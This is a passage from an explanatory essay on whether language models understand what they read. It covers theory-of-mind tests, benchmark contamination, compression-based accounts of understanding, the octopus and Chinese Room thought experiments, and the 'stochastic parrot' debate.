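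Trott and colleagues wrote new stories to avoid this problem, as did Kosinski. Kosinski wrote his in August 2021, and the models he tested were trained on text from before September 2021, so they are very unlikely to have seen these exact stories. He also argues that similar stories should not all be excluded from the training data, because a model that learns theory of mind from text must learn it from text about people with false beliefs, and children seem to learn partly from stories too. The true-belief and reversed versions matter more than whether the stories are new, because a model relying on a memorized plot would get some of them wrong.

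Newer models may have trained on the tests themselves and on discussions of them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn of "training away", in which a company updates a model on examples it failed, and the model then passes those examples without having learned anything more general. This makes GPT-5's perfect score on a simple story hard to interpret.

The shared mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found counts against simple memorization, because a Python program shares no plot with a story about a food truck. They accept that a very abstract template might still explain their results. New stories with varied plots are a harder test. Sclar and colleagues (2025) generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects in many combinations. They report that on stories chosen to be difficult for models, GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was never right. Choosing difficult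 stories makes these scores much lower than typical ones, but the models clearly had no general method that worked on every combination. GPT-5 and its successors may do better.

### From knowing a belief to predicting an action

Novels usually show what a character does, rather than stating what the character believes and then testing the reader on it. To make sense of the action, the reader has to combine what the character believes with what the character wants. Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track people's beliefs but struggled to work out what those people would do as a result.

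Intentions can also be hard to infer from what people say. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognizing indirect requests, such as a remark about the cold from someone who wants a window closed, but it did badly at recognizing when someone had been tactless by mistake. Further tests suggested that it could make the necessary inference but was too cautious to commit to a conclusion. A model can therefore score low because of how it answers questions, even when it can make the right prediction.

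Some newer tests require models to act on others' beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would lead others to hold particular beliefs. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Sahin and colleagues describe another 2026 study, in which language models played a word game that requires players to consider what their teammates and opponents know. The models did worse than both people and simple programs that compare word meanings.

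These results don't measure how well the same models would predict a schemer in a novel. A reader can follow a con artist's plan without being able to carry it out. The models' scores also reflect later training.

The passages about Sean test prediction more directly, because in half of them the model only has to predict the next word in a description of what he does. GPT-3 leaned towards the book's true location in that half, and towards the old location when the sentence said what Sean "thinks". But whether Sean had seen the book being moved changed GPT-3's predictions more when the sentence described an action than when it described a thought. GPT-3 was therefore using something about what Sean knew to predict what he would do, although less reliably than attentive readers do.

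## Whether accurate prediction is understanding

Suppose a future base model predicted what Sean would do next as well as any attentive reader, and did equally well with freezers and murderers. According to the fifth premise, this model would thereby understand what the text is about. We can't test that by measuring its loss, because people who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about what "understand" means.

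### Four senses of understanding

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) separates two accounts of understanding by comparing two hypothetical programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements, and the other calculates it with the formula d = ½gt². On one test, the table is right 83% of the time and the formula 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. If understanding is the ability to get answers right, the program with the table understands falling objects better, but if it is having the right model inside, the program with the formula does, because the formula represents how distance depends on time.

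Some people require more than either account does. They may insist on the right history, such as a causal connection between the system and the things it is supposed to understand, or on subjective experience. So someone who asks whether a language model understands a story about ice cream in a freezer could be asking any of four questions. Can it continue the story correctly and answer questions about it? Does it contain a model of the situation, in which cold keeps ice cream solid? Does its word "freezer" refer to real freezers? Is it aware of understanding anything?

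If understanding is performance, the fifth premise is nearly true by definition, since predicting well is a kind of performance. Even then, the premise covers only what a system can do with text, while a person who understands freezers can also recognize or repair one.

A system can predict perfectly without the right internal model, as the lookup table in the artificial-grammar experiment by Liu, Xie and colleagues showed. Low loss on real text is evidence of such a model only if no lookup table could predict that text as well and training finds general solutions.

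Low loss also can't be what makes a model's words refer to things. If training on text by people who have used freezers is enough to connect the word "freezer" to freezers, then a bad model trained on the same text has the same connection. If it isn't enough, lowering the loss on that text won't create one.

Loss can't show whether a system is aware, because two systems that output the same probabilities have the same loss even if only one is aware. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the view that people understand "tickle" by connecting the word to a sensation. A model could predict everything people write about tickling without ever having felt a tickle.

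### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds sensible conversations without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit in an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block argued that it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers. If he is right, a machine could perform perfectly without understanding anything.

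The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated 0.46 bits per character for web text. At that rate there are roughly 2⁴⁶⁰ typical passages of 1,000 characters, or about 10¹³⁸, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No language model can store a table of them all, so a model that predicts new text well must be using regularities in the text.

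Block knew that his machine was impractical, but a machine that is possible only in principle can still refute a definition of intelligence. His example counts against the claim that understanding is just good performance. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that good performance by a system of realistic size is evidence of something better than a lookup table.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) bases an account of understanding on this idea of compression. A system understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if we can describe it more briefly than by listing the data and the description predicts better than chance. On this account, a system that only memorizes understands nothing, one with a compact and general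 model understands a great deal, and most systems fall in between.

Freeborn argues that neural networks often understand things in this sense, but that their understanding is "fractured". They tend to rely on many fragments that each work in a limited area, instead of a few general principles. The heuristics that Llama 3 uses for arithmetic fit this description, although Freeborn's own cases come from areas such as geometry, algebra and games. Freeborn also separates whether a language model understands language from whether that gives it an understanding of the world, two questions that people often confuse.

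Mitchell and Krakauer set a higher standard, associating human understanding with compact models of causes. They compare the growth of understanding to the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. By that standard, the transformer that predicted orbits by fitting ellipses reached Kepler's stage but not Newton's.

### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that language models lack understanding is about how words connect to the world. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In the slides for their talk, included in the University of Washington's *Neural language models*, they define form as things like marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. On their definition, understanding an expression means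 working out what the speaker intends to communicate with it.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, though it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts B off and answers in B's place. It can easily imitate small talk, and when A describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea! Great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only a stick and asks what to do. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never encountered bears or sticks, only the words for them. "You're not going to get away with this!" was one of GPT-2's replies when they gave it A's request for help.

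Later models do much better on the bear example. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that GPT-3 gave reasonable-sounding advice when Gwern prompted it carefully. Current chatbots don't need careful prompting. But the web contains plenty of advice about bears, so a model may answer well only by recall, while the octopus had to deal with something new. Michael also points out that Bender and Koller meant the story as an illustration, not a test. They claim that the octopus would eventually fail some test, and no single success can refute that.

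A stronger reply is that much of meaning is structure, which a system can learn from text. Michael imagines that the octopus has learned where every color word belongs on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without ever having seen a color that anyone named. When it comes ashore, A shows it what "light", "warm" and "saturated" mean, and it can then use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that it learned the meaning of "lavender" partly underwater and partly on land. In an online discussion of the paper, Bender agreed that a toehold outside language, combined with the structure of text, could in principle take a learner "a long ways".

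Text may even contain some information about its own meaning. In another example, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub but never shown any program's output. They argue that it couldn't learn to run a program, because nothing in its training data specifies what running one does. But programmers also write tests of their code. If a function called "twice" doubles numbers, a test might read "assertEquals(twice(4), 8)". To predict the 8, a model has to work out what the function returns. Bender and Koller accept that tests contain some information about meaning, but say that a developer would have to equip the model to recognize them. Michael replies that the developer may have to do very little, because predicting the next token already includes predicting the results of tests.

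These replies narrow Bender and Koller's claim. Text can't show a model what lavender looks like, but it may supply nearly everything else about the word. Many current systems also train on images, which provide part of the link between words and things that text lacks, so the argument applies most directly to models trained only on text.

### Reading entailment from probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that the probabilities of text carry one part of meaning, entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round.

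The proof starts with very simple speakers, who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that speakers are equally likely to think that John has zero, one, two or three cats, and that each has ten true sentences to choose from. Half of them believe "at least two cats", so the probability that a speaker says it twice in a row is ½ × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.5%. The probability of "at least two cats" followed by "a cat" is also 0.5%, since everyone who believes the first believes the second. In the other direction, the probabilities differ. "A cat" followed by "a cat" has a probability of 0.75%, but "a cat" followed by "at least two cats" has only 0.5%. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

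p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and continues with y. An ideal predictor's probabilities match these, so we could work out from them which sentences entail which, even if the predictor had never encountered a cat.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The researchers therefore also studied speakers who follow the principles of the philosopher Paul Grice and try to be informative without wasting words. Such speakers are more likely to say a sentence the more it tells the listener and the less effort it takes. If y follows from x, saying it after x tells the listener nothing, so only the effort counts. It is then exactly as pointless after x as it would be after y itself. For Gricean speakers, x entails y when

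p(xy)/p(x, end) = p(yy)/p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops there, so each side compares adding y with stopping. A later correction noted that the equation can also hold, misleadingly, when y nearly contradicts x.

A real model could come very close to the lowest possible loss and still fail this test. The equation uses p(yy), the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. These speakers rarely do that, so a bad estimate of it barely raises the loss. Counting sentences in a corpus isn't practical either. It would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text for four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3's training data contained, and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences.

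Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The test distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, but the models mostly gave entailed sentences a *higher* probability, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The likely reason is that people repeat themselves and summarize. One reviewer, for example, complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." In six collections of text, between one sentence in about 400 and one in about 50 followed from the sentences before it, whereas on the researchers' assumptions strict Gricean speakers would produce at most one in about 22,000.

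On general collections of sentence pairs, the reversed test worked better for models with lower loss, and it improved during the training of a base model from the Pythia series. This is some evidence that better prediction brings more sensitivity to meaning. However, entailed sentences often share words with the text before them, and language models tend to copy, so part of the effect may be unrelated to entailment. The theorem also covers only relations between sentences, and someone can know that having two cats entails having a cat without knowing which animals are cats.

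### The Chinese Room

Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail sooner or later, but the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a machine could pass every test and still not understand. Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. He follows the book to send back replies as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer also only follows instructions for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

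Critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics don't accept this, because a system that runs inside his head might understand something he doesn't.

The scale of the task is another reason to distrust our intuitions about the room. To produce one token, GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 175 billion parameters. A person doing one operation per second would need about 11,000 years per token. Few people can reliably judge what such a process does or doesn't understand. This weakens the thought experiment but doesn't refute it.

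If Searle is right, the fifth premise is false for conscious understanding, however low the loss. But his argument applies equally to every computer program, including one that calculates from the laws of physics whether ice cream will melt. It therefore gives no more reason to doubt that a system trained to predict text understands than to doubt that any other program does.

### "Just" predicting the next word

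Another common objection is about prediction in particular. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as stitching together pieces of language from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They call it a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random). On this view, the meaning in a chatbot's answer comes from the reader. People read meaning into the output of even very simple programs, such as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, so fluent text is weak evidence of understanding.

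But the description confuses how a model learns with what it has learned to do. Better predictions lower the loss, but the training objective doesn't specify how the model should make them. The small network that learned modular addition was trained only to predict the right symbol, and it ended up using sines and cosines. The phrase "pattern completion" doesn't specify the method either. A system that continues "226 − 68 =" with "158" completes a pattern whether it remembers the answer, combines heuristics or subtracts digit by digit.

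Keller and Eisenmann (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026) call it a misconception that a simple objective implies simple processing. For example, evolution favored whatever helped organisms survive and reproduce, which led to much more complicated goals, such as protecting territory and forming social bonds.

Scott Alexander develops the comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He describes two levels of optimization in people. Evolution shaped how the brain learns, and according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain then learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn to add partly because addition helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet someone doing a sum is just doing arithmetic, without thinking about the teacher's next word or about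 having children. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution, and next-token prediction to the brain's prediction of sensory input.

Alexander also discusses how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, a method that would be hard to guess from the training objective.

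The comparison with people is imperfect. Predictive coding is still a theory, and Alexander calls its similarity to next-token prediction very close but not exact. A brain also learns from the results of its own actions, while a base model learns from text that people have already written. But even if predictive coding is wrong, being trained to predict the next word is not, by itself, evidence that a system doesn't understand.

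### The opposite mistake

Evolution also produced bacteria, which survive and reproduce very well without thinking. An objective doesn't always produce thinking, even when thinking would help achieve it. Likewise, even if understanding would lower a model's loss, training may not have produced it. On the path task designed by Bachmann and Nagarajan, the best predictor would work out the route, but the trained models guessed the first step.

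Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which a shortcut looked like understanding. A benchmark gave models an argument and asked which of two statements was consistent with it. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it isn't. BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, did almost as well as people on this benchmark. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the questions to remove such clues, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

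A failed test can also be misleading. Keller and Eisenmann argue that one failure proves a complete lack of understanding only if understanding is all or nothing, and that people have mental abilities to different degrees. BERT's failure shows that it hadn't learned to evaluate arguments of this kind, but it might still have known that stealing cars is a crime.

To find out what training has produced, researchers have to examine the model's mechanism, as they did with the Othello model's internal board, or test the model on cases where a shortcut and the real rule give different answers, as Ullman did with the transparent popcorn bag.

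### A divided field

Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, not about any existing model. The survey predates the release of ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

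Bender has continued to reject the idea. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "synthetic text extruding machines". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, disagrees. He argued on the television program *60 Minutes* in 2023 that a system has to understand a sentence to predict the next word really accurately. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that systems trained on language alone are "doomed to a shallow understanding", which implies they have some understanding.

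Bender and Hinton are partly talking about different things. Hinton's claim is about what a system must work out to predict well, while Bender's is about speakers' intentions and the world outside language. A model could work out why the councilmen refused the permit and still lack the connection to real councilmen that Bender requires. But they also disagree about what the models do, since a machine that only stitches phrases together, as Bender describes, would not work anything out.

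Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that language models may have a new kind of understanding. They expect it to suit problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and human understanding to suit problems with little data and clear causes. Later results don't fit this division well. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants need long chains of reasoning more than a large store of facts.
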